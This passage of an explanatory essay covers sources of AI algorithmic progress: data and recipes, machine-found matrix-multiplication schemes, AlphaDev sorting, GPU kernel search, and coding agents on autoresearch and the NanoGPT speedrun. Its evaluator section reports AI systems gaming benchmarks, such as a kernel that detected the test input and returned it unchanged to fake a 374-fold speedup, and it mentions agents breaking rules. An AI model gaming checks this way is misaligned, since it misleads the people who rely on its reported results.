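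Measured separately, the gains from the 2025 recipe and data multiply to 44x, with data supplying about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. But the yearly rate Patel and Han report for the two together implies only about 15x over six years. The gains therefore overlap when measured in computation, although Patel and Han found that the effects of recipe and data on the benchmark score mostly add.

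Data may account for a smaller share of the gains in large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. In a comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, run at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, most older web data sets were within a factor of three of one another, though the researchers who made the comparison claimed a factor of ten for their own new data set. The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a broad collection that includes computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 data on Patel and Han's tests, which mostly measure knowledge of ordinary English prose.

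A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives data a similar weight. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's newer project nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from more efficient code. The division is a guess that fits the total, but it is a useful check because it accounts for the saving without a large stream of algorithmic discoveries.

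None of these experiments included post-training, the training a model gets after pretraining. Its most important recent form is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches a model to reason at length before it replies. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about 10 times the pretraining computation, though they cost much more to run. Anson Ho's personal best guess, which takes data and post-training into account, is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

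Part of that fall comes from leaving some computation out of the count. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model. The data also don't show whether these wider gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common measure of capability, had too few comparable models to test this.

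### What a small-scale search would have found

Past gains seem to have come from a few large finds and many small ones. Small changes to the LSTM or the transformer would have produced plenty of improvements, but by Gundlach and colleagues' figures most of them gave less than 1.5x. The main evidence against this view is the speedrun, where small steps multiplied to 31x. However, the speedrun's gains seem to shrink with scale, and some of them come from tuning to one machine and one target.

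Large improvements are sometimes easy to recognize. Even in networks with a few million weights, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM, while no single refinement reached 2x, so a test using little compute would have identified the transformer as soon as somebody proposed it. Researchers could also reach it in steps. They had been adding attention to recurrent translation networks since 2014, three years before the transformer dropped the recurrence.

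Other finds would have looked unimportant in small experiments. The Chinchilla rule made almost no difference at 10¹⁹ operations, and Canon layers showed no clear benefit in Allen-Zhu's smaller experiments. Mixtures of experts may be another example, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026. It cites one study that estimates a 7x gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with computation. Counting even the assumed 2x as scale-dependent would raise the 88% in the reconstruction to about 97%.

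Reinforcement learning probably has a threshold of its own, because a model must sometimes succeed to have any successes to learn from. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, there is only a 6% chance that any will succeed. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, at least one success is almost certain. An experimenter who tried reinforcement learning on a weak model could reasonably have concluded that the method doesn't work.

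Small tests can also make a change look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data improved results when training used little computation and worsened them when it used a lot. A search that ranks designs at one small size will therefore keep some changes whose benefit shrinks at larger sizes and discard some whose benefit would have grown.

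Testing each design at several sizes and comparing the slopes avoids part of this problem. Three days on eight older GPUs were enough for Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments to show that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened with scale. But slopes measured on small models can also mislead, as happened with the Kaplan rule.

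## Machine search for matrix multiplication, sorting and GPU kernels

Tests of network designs are slow and noisy, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Tests of some other parts of an AI system avoid most of these problems. A computer can confirm in a fraction of a second that an algorithm for multiplying two matrices is correct, and it can time a short program within seconds. Most of the arithmetic in AI training is matrix multiplication, so better algorithms and faster programs can speed up training. Machine search has set several records in this kind of work since 2022, which gives some idea of what it can find when tests take little computation and nearly always give the same answer.

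### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) by one with rows (e, f) and (g, h) gives a matrix with rows

(ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh).

The usual method calculates these eight products one by one. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven:

m₁ = (a + d)(e + h), m₂ = (c + d)e, m₃ = a(f − h), m₄ = d(g − e),

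m₅ = (a + b)h, m₆ = (c − a)(e + f), m₇ = (b − d)(g + h).

Adding and subtracting them gives the four entries of the answer:

- top left: m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- top right: m₃ + m₅
- bottom left: m₂ + m₄
- bottom right: m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

The top right entry, for example, is af − ah + ah + bh, which equals af + bh as it should.

Strassen's method saves work on large matrices because each letter in its formulas can stand for a block of a matrix as well as a single number. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns splits into four blocks with 512 rows and columns each, and the formulas multiply two such matrices using seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating the split leaves only single numbers after ten rounds, for a total of 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) multiplications, compared with 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) for the usual method. Each split also requires 18 additions and subtractions instead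 of four. That extra work seems to outweigh the saved multiplication when the letters are single numbers, but it matters less as the blocks grow, because adding two blocks takes far less work than multiplying them.

For n-by-n matrices, the number of products is 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807 instead of n³. A scheme that multiplies k-by-k matrices with R products gives an exponent of log R / log k. Removing even one product from a small case therefore lowers the exponent for matrices of every size, if the scheme works on blocks.

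### Shorter schemes for 4-by-4 matrices

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) turned the search for a scheme with fewer products into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table that records which entries of the two matrices contribute to which entry of the answer. For 4-by-4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers, of which 64 are ones and the rest zeros. Each move adds one product to the scheme. The player chooses which entries of the left matrix to combine, which entries of the right matrix to combine, and which entries of the answer receive the result. The program then subtracts that product's contribution from the table. Reaching a table of all zeros proves that the scheme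 is correct.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaTensor uses a neural network to suggest moves and to estimate how many more products a position needs, combined with a search that looks several moves ahead. A position usually allows more than 10¹² moves, compared with hundreds in chess or Go, and finding the shortest scheme is NP-hard in general. The program loses a point for every move, and an unfinished game loses extra points according to an estimate of how many products are still missing. A near miss therefore scores better than a hopeless attempt, and the network can learn from the difference. Because of this feedback, the search isn't a needle-in-a-haystack search in the sense used here, although DeepMind likened the task to finding tiny needles in a gigantic haystack.

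AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices using 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of products needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one from 80 to 76. For 4-by-4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, it found more than 14,000 nonequivalent schemes that matched the record of 49 products, but none that beat it. Mathematicians had known only one 49-product scheme, Strassen's. Schemes as good as the record were therefore much more common than anyone had realized, although a better one remained hard to find.

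*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) describes a much simpler search. Its graph has a point for every correct scheme and a link between schemes that differ by one small change, called a flip. The search follows these links at random. For example, suppose a scheme adds the product xy to one entry of the answer and xz to another. After a flip, it adds x(y + z) to the first entry, subtracts xz from it, and adds xz to the second. The answer and the number of products stay the same. After many flips, two products sometimes become identical, and the scheme can drop one of them.

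Most steps leave the number of products unchanged, so that number doesn't guide the walk. The walk still works because every neighbour of a correct scheme is also correct and a step takes almost no computation. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Kauers and Moosbauer cut its record for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 products to 95. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) extends the method by linking the graphs for different matrix sizes.

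### AlphaEvolve and the current records

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs an evolutionary search over programs, using language models to make the changes. The system picks a program from its database, shows it to a model along with other good programs and their scores, and asks for an edit. It then runs the edited program, scores it and stores the result.

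For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for schemes by gradient training, and edited that program rather than the schemes themselves. Each version was scored on the fewest products it reached and the fraction of random starts that reached that number. Novikov and colleagues say this score provides "a signal for AlphaEvolve to hill-climb". An edit counts as progress if it makes the program match the existing record more often, even without beating it. After 15 successive changes to the optimizer, the loss and other parts, the program found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 products.

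According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 of 54 matrix sizes, matched it for 38, and fell short for the other two. For 5-by-5 matrices, it only matched the 93 multiplications that Moosbauer and Poole had reached with a flip-graph search. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse in a test where the language model always had to start from the original program. Good programs were therefore useful starting points for better ones, as hill-climbing requires.

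The records for 4-by-4 matrices depend on the number system:

| Products | Number system | Exponent | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | any | 3 | usual method |
| 49 | any | 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 |
| 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 | 2.777 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 48 | complex numbers | 2.792 | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 |
| 48 | any that allows division by 2 | 2.792 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, June 2025 |

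The scheme with 47 products relies on 1 + 1 = 0, so it doesn't work for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme works for them, but it multiplies complex numbers, and each such product takes several ordinary ones. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a scheme that avoids complex multiplications. Some older schemes use fewer than 49 products, but they don't work on blocks, so they don't lower the exponent.

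A method with a lower exponent isn't necessarily faster in practice, because additions also take time. For large matrices, the total number of operations is roughly a constant times n raised to the exponent. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, give a constant of 10.84 for the first 48-product scheme without complex numbers and 5.73 for a good version of the 49-product scheme. With those constants, the 48-product scheme would need fewer operations only for matrices with more than 10¹⁸ rows. Dumas and colleagues cut its constant to 7.38, lowering the threshold to about 24 million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices to a form that needs fewer additions, the constants fall to 5.67 and 5.00, and the threshold to about 4,500 rows. These thresholds ignore smaller terms and the time it takes to move data,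 but they show that most of the practical gain came after the record, from a further computer search for ways to share additions.

AlphaTensor's developers also tried rewarding speed directly, timing each scheme on an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. AlphaTensor found schemes that used the same number of products as Strassen's but ran faster. Some used more additions, which the software could merge into fewer steps. But schemes tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Communications of the ACM described AlphaTensor's results as more theoretical than practical at that point.

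Other research seeks the lowest possible exponent for enormous matrices, without regard to practical use. Every improvement in the past 40 years has come from one technique, the laser method, which now involves solving a large optimization problem. Any valid solution proves an upper limit on the exponent. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, solved a version with 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000 and lowered the limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Better use of gradient descent produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimizer produced the rest. The last three improvements shrank from 0.000314 to 0.000213 to 0.000162, even though solutions can be checked exactly.

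### Sorting short lists

AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, searched for faster ways to sort lists. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) again sets up the problem as a game. Each move adds an instruction to a program in assembly language, which spells out the steps a processor carries out one at a time. The score depends on whether the program sorts its test lists correctly and on how short or fast it is. Programs for very short lists can be tested on every possible input, since three different numbers can arrive in only six orders.

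AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the version it replaced, and its program for sorting five has 42 instead of 46. The old program for three numbers found the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's version saves an instruction by comparing only A with B.

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, reports that the new routines made a widely used C++ library up to 70% faster on short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The library sorts a long list by repeatedly dividing it into smaller ones and uses the new routines only at the end, so most of the work on a long list is unaffected.

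Some computer scientists questioned how new the discovery was. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, reported that the chatbot GPT-4 had suggested removing the same instruction when he asked it to improve the old program. Cassio Neri's note *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) then presented a better program for sorting three numbers. These results suggest that the improvement was easy to find and that AlphaDev's result was not the best possible, but they don't cast doubt on whether its programs were correct or faster than the old ones. Easy improvements to important code can evidently go unnoticed for years until a person or a program looks for them.

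### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a low-level program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, by splitting the work among a graphics processor's many parallel units. Two kernels for the same operation should give the same answer but can differ greatly in speed. Kernels often spend much of their running time moving numbers between memory and the processing units. A common remedy is fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back.

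AlphaEvolve improved several kernels that Google uses. One multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by cutting them into tiles that fit into fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, so engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules, scoring them by the kernel's run time on real TPUs. The tile size affects only the speed, so the search could not break the kernel. AlphaEvolve worked with half of the matrix shapes that engineers use, and its developers kept the other half for testing. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average, and finding them took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

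AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster by editing code that a compiler had already optimized. Such edits can introduce errors, so the system compared each new version's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models write kernels. Its 250 tasks have three levels: single operations, short chains of operations and whole networks. To succeed, a kernel has to give the right output and run faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a popular neural network library. According to *AutoSci*'s (2026) summary of the original results, the best models in early 2025 succeeded on the first try for 12%, 36% and 12% of tasks at the three levels. When DeepSeek-R1 could revise its kernels over ten rounds of feedback, its success rate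 at the middle level rose from 36% to 72%.

### Flaws in the evaluator

GPU kernels are harder to check exactly than matrix multiplication schemes. A scheme is correct if a fixed set of equations holds, but an automatic test can try a kernel on only some of its possible inputs. A search that rewards speed will also favour any program that passes the test without doing the required computation.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels Sakana described as 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside users soon found that some of these speedups weren't real, and one user measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found loopholes in the evaluation code. One loophole, in how the code handled memory, had let some kernels get past the correctness check.

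*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in KernelBench. All its random test inputs lay between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the test input by its size and returned the input unchanged. Because the input contained no negative numbers, the output was correct, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues added inputs that were larger, smaller or negative.

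They also found that the baseline was too slow. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can turn this on with one line of code. KernelBench's baseline had left this setting off, so a kernel could appear faster just by using it. Optimizer studies had a similar flaw because they compared new methods with a badly tuned AdamW.

With both corrections, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times that of PyTorch, mostly because of the faster baseline. This was still the best result among the seven models tested. The average understates how useful the kernels are, because they still beat PyTorch on about 53% of the tasks, and an engineer can keep PyTorch's version for the rest. Each model made only five independent attempts per task, without feedback, so the result is weak evidence of what a longer search would find.

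### A search that learns as it goes

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer search on kernel competitions that human experts had already entered. Its method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, many starting from good earlier solutions. The method then adjusts the model's weights to make the best attempts more likely. A full run costs about $500.

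The main competition was for TriMul, an operation in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The table shows run times in microseconds on four kinds of GPU.

| Kernel | A100 | H100 | B200 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human entry | 4,532 | 1,371 | 1,039 | 2,516 |
| Best of 25,600 independent attempts | 9,220 | 5,390 | 3,255 | 4,902 |
| TTT-Discover | 2,198 | 1,161 | 914 | 1,556 |

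TTT-Discover's kernel ran 1.14 to 2.06 times as fast as the best human entry. TTT-Discover had timed its attempts only on the H100, but the gains carried over to three other chips. The competition's organizers found that the kernel used much the same strategy as the best human entries but fused more of the operations. They also warned that the kernel's use of 16-bit numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause errors in full applications.

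The independent attempts used the same language model and the same number of tries, but their best kernel took three to five times as long to run as TTT-Discover's. Very fast kernels were therefore too rare to find by sampling alone, but building on earlier attempts found them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reusing good solutions and how much from retraining the model. The pattern didn't hold for a number theory problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where the best of 25,600 independent attempts was already better than AlphaEvolve's result.

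In a second competition, for an attention kernel from the Chinese company DeepSeek, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry. Its kernels relied mainly on one setting of PyTorch's automatic compiler. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses a related method on TriMul. It trains only a small model, whose suggestions guide a larger model that writes the code, and each run makes 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600.

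### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

A faster kernel saves time only on its own part of a run. If it takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total is

(1 − p) + p/s

of the old one. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and one kernel accounts for five of them. Making the kernel 23% faster cuts its share to about 4.1 days, so the whole run takes 99.1 days. Doubling its speed brings the total to 97.5 days, and even a genuine 374-fold speedup would only bring it to about 95.

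AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The formula implies that this kernel had accounted for about 5% of the time. Other large local gains shrink in the same way:

| Improvement | Local gain | Gain in the larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's matrix kernel | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| AlphaDev's short sorts | up to 70% faster | about 1.7% faster on long lists |

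A 1% saving is still valuable when a training run uses thousands of chips for months. AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Savings on individual kernels can also add up. If every kernel in a training run became 23% faster, the whole run would take 19% less time. Automation makes speeding up every kernel more realistic, because engineers would otherwise spend months on each one.

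### When each test is a training run

Kernels suit search partly because they are quick to test. A correct new kernel also computes the same function as the old one, apart from small rounding differences, so nobody has to retrain the model to check that it still works. Savings from separate kernels add up predictably. The benefit of a new architecture or optimizer is harder to predict, but such a change can reduce the arithmetic that training needs, which a faster kernel for the same operation generally can't do.

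The difference in testing time is large. TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts at one kernel. Testing that many neural network designs would occupy a machine with eight chips for about 47 years if each test took 16 hours, as each of Zhao and colleagues' smaller runs did. At the NanoGPT speedrun's 1.43 minutes per run, it would take about 25 days. METR noted in July 2026 that developers may not know how well a change to pretraining works on the largest models until they have spent millions of dollars on computation.

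Noise is a further obstacle in the speedrun, whereas a scheme for multiplying matrices needs only one check. When METR let AI agents try to improve the speedrun, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but their gains vanished when METR measured the final programs again.

These obstacles don't rule out a similar search over network designs. AlphaEvolve usually needs thousands of candidates, not millions, and its developers consider about 100 hours of computation per candidate feasible. One of Zhao and colleagues' runs takes 128 chip-hours, so 2,000 of them would keep 1,000 chips busy for about 11 days, which a large company can easily afford. Getting results from small tests to transfer to larger models is harder, because spending more computing power on small tests doesn't solve that problem.

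## Language-model agents that search training code

Researchers automated the search for parts of language models before language models could write useful code. The best-known finds came from evolutionary searches at Google, which made random changes to a population of designs and kept the better ones. In 2019, a search produced the Evolved Transformer using roughly 33,000 TPU hours. It did well at small sizes, but the ordinary transformer overtook it as models grew.

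Primer, from 2021, came from a search that rearranged basic operations instead of choosing among ready-made layers. One of its two main changes, squaring ReLU's output, became widely used. The resulting activation, ReLU², helped set an early speedrun record and did well in Zhao and colleagues' re-test. The other was a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, much as Allen-Zhu's Canon layers do.

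A 2023 project found the optimizer Lion by searching over short programs. Each search typically ran on 100 TPU chips for about three days. Lion uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, so it needs less memory than AdamW. When Wen and colleagues re-tested Lion and other optimizers, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

Most random changes to a program break it or make it worse. A language model can propose sensible edits because it has learned from a great deal of code and many papers about training neural networks. It can also change any line, so it doesn't need a predefined list of options.

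### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in early 2026, is a very simple search of this kind. A person writes instructions in plain English, and a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) does the rest. Data Science Dojo's *karpathy autoresearch explained* breaks the loop into five steps:

1. The agent reads the instructions and the training file, which is about 630 lines long and contains the whole model, optimizer and training procedure.
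2. It decides on a change and edits the file.
3. It trains a small language model for five minutes.
4. It reads off the validation score and the peak memory use.
5. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

The agent then starts again from the current best version. The score is the pretraining loss in bits per byte of text, instead of per token, so that models with different vocabularies are comparable. The agent can't edit the data preparation or the scoring code.

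This is almost pure hill-climbing. Because the time limit is fixed, an edit can succeed by making each training step faster or by making the model learn more from each step. The loop normally tests each edit only once, so noise can give a useless edit a good score. The agent then keeps that edit, and later edits have to beat its score.

Karpathy left the loop running for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small language-model project. He reported that the agent tried roughly 700 changes and that about 20 of them (3%) lowered the loss. These improvements added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%, an average of about 0.6% per change. They combined and transferred better than most of the published improvements described earlier. One likely reason is that the agent, like the speedrun's contributors,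 tested each edit on top of the previous ones. The larger model had only twice as many layers, though, and is still tiny by current standards.

Agents kept a similar share of their attempts in post-training. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improve a small model's scores on seven benchmarks. With ready-made tools for preparing data and running training, the agents trained and evaluated 111 versions and kept seven improvements, or 6%. With only a command line, they kept five from 86.

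### Architecture changes or better settings

An agent that may edit anything can improve a model by changing its architecture or just by tuning its settings. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, separated the two in 3,106 five-minute training runs of models with about 8.6 million weights. The models learned from English text, from proteins or from drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. The study compared four conditions:

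- an agent based on GPT-5.4 that could change both architecture and settings;
- the same agent, restricted to settings such as the learning rate;
- architectures drawn at random, with default settings;
- the starting design, unchanged.

Wijaya ran each search three to five times, with about 100 experiments per run. On English text, the starting design scored 1.153 bits per byte. Tuning alone lowered this to 1.147 on average, and the full agent reached 1.123, so Wijaya attributes 81% of the improvement to architecture. On molecules, tuning alone lowered the score from about 0.596 to 0.581, better than the full agent's 0.586. On proteins, all conditions finished within 0.3% of one another.

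Wijaya concludes that architecture search is counterproductive for molecules, but the evidence is mixed. The tuning agent improved significantly faster than the full agent, but the difference between their final scores was not statistically significant. The likely explanation is that the default architecture was already good enough, so the full agent spent part of its 100 experiments on changes that didn't help.

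The contribution of the language model's judgement is less clear. The full agent clearly beat random architectures on molecules, but on text, where architecture mattered most, its advantage was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With only three random searches, the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

The agents found different architectures for different kinds of data. Wijaya then tested 41 of their innovations on the other kinds and found that none made the score more than 1% worse. This suggests that the architectures differed mostly because each agent tried things in a different order, and that a search can reach similarly good designs in several ways. However, 1% is large compared with the search's total improvement, which was only 2.6% on text and 1.7% on molecules. For instance, the best protein architecture scored 0.8% worse on text than the text architecture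 did, a loss of almost a third of the search's gain on text.

Five-minute training runs are a rough guide to how designs will rank after longer training. Wijaya trained 20 architectures for both five minutes and two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.54, which corresponds to ordering roughly 69% of pairs correctly. An agent that relies on such short runs can find large improvements but will often pick the worse of two similar designs.

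### Early agents in the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun gives agents a human record to compete with. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested models from early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent starts with the code of one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup it recovers,

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record).

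If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9.2, it scores 40%.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. Even with pseudocode and a written explanation of the next record, the best agent averaged 46%. The hints gave away the idea, so much of the shortfall must have come from trouble turning it into working code. The benchmark therefore measures the programming ability of early-2025 models more than the difficulty of finding the improvements. Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

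*NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code along with autoresearch. The agents recovered 9.3% of human progress. They spent most of their computation tuning hyperparameters and rarely tried new algorithms. Claude Code and autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex but still tended to avoid implementing them.

Meanwhile, agents began to contribute to the speedrun itself. METR (2026) found four records credited to an AI agent alongside a person. None involved a deep idea, but one agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contributor had noticed.

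### Ten thousand runs for sixty steps

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the speedrun's optimizer track for about two weeks in the spring. This track counts training steps instead of time. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. The Opus 4.7 agent lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, and the GPT-5.5 agent reached 2,950.

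The gain was only 60 steps, or 2%, for so much computation because most of the runs went into catching up with human contributors. In the first round, the agents reached 3,100 and 3,205 steps. Human contributors then did better, and the agents adopted their new ideas before setting a record of their own. The winning recipe relied heavily on variants of Muon that people had published during those weeks.

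Prime Intellect also ran a round in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents were good at tuning and at combining known methods, but they didn't produce a new method that worked.

Some of the agents' failures came from poor experimental habits. They often tried a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, so they may have rejected good ideas. For example, they dropped the optimizer SOAP in the first round, yet the final record uses it for some of the weights. They also kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. They used only about 5% of their runs to remove harmful components, but one thorough pass saved about 20 steps, a third of the final margin over the human record.

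The agents weren't fully autonomous. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or got stuck on one method. Opus 4.7 repeatedly stopped after reporting that it had run out of options, which left it idle for about 22 hours in the first round.

### Newer models without internet access

Later models did much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs on the same track with 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access, so they couldn't copy new human records. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human result was 2,600. A claimed improvement had to hold up across eight training runs by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

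| Model | Fewest steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps overall | Share of the gap to the human record | Days of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

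These are the best runs, usually chosen from at least three, and promising runs got more time. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model, so small differences in the table mean little. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same time, number of experiments or amount of generated text.

GPT-5.5's result shows how much the earlier record depended on human ideas. The model had reached 2,950 steps with access to published work and two weeks of effort, but got only to 3,234 when working offline for about a day. The shorter run explains part of the difference, but several newer models got well below 3,200 in the same amount of time.

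Almost all the models found similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The best models differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of ideas after one bad run or treated bugs in their own code as evidence that an idea didn't work. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and used all eight runs only when a result looked promising.

Many models also measured the noise themselves. Training the same recipe twice with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable, but this difference is much smaller than the difference between seeds. A model that discovered this could compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller gains without using more compute. Measurement noise makes a design space look more rugged than it is, so better measurement makes the same space easier to search.

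The best agents also went beyond simple hill-climbing, which keeps only changes that help immediately. After adding a component, they tested whether the older ones were still useful. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new kind of normalization made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began looking for pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest of this kind saved 31 steps.

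### Predicting which experiments will work

The plain autoresearch loop uses past results only by having the language model read them. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical model that predicts the score of each proposed edit and how uncertain that prediction is. The language model proposes many edits, and the system runs training with the one that has the greatest expected improvement, which is the average gain over the current best score, counting outcomes that don't beat it as zero.

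This rule can favour a risky edit over a safe one. Suppose one edit will certainly improve the score by 0.001, while another has an expected change of zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second edit fails half the time, but the agent then discards it, so only the test is wasted. If those failures count as zero, the edit's expected improvement is about 0.004, so the system tries it first. When progress stalls, the language model can add new kinds of change for the statistical model to evaluate.

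The plain loop started at 1.0069 bits per byte and levelled off at 0.9767 after about 255 runs on an H100 GPU. The guided search reached 0.9342, a reduction 2.4 times as large. But a longer plain run of 875 experiments reached about 0.956, which cuts the ratio to 1.4. Guidance still seems to help, but part of its apparent advantage came from stopping the plain loop early.

Most of the changes listed for the guided result are familiar ideas, including QK-Norm, windowed attention, ReLU² and Muon. Karpathy's training file already contained at least ReLU² and Muon, so the list seems to include parts of the final recipe that the search didn't discover. The largest contribution came from a memory for short sequences of tokens, which the model can look up with almost no computation. This memory resembles a component that human contributors had added to the speedrun.

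Another approach is to train the language model to make better proposals. Learning from real experiments would take too much computation, since reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of proposals and testing one can take 45 GPU-hours. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, therefore had a second language model, GPT-6 Sol, predict how well each proposal would work, based on the results of 100 real experiments. They used these predictions to train Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model.

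Lin and colleagues then tested the proposals by training models on tasks that the proposer had not seen. The table shows the gains over a reference recipe for ordinary language models, which predict the next token. The unit is a thousandth of a bit per byte.

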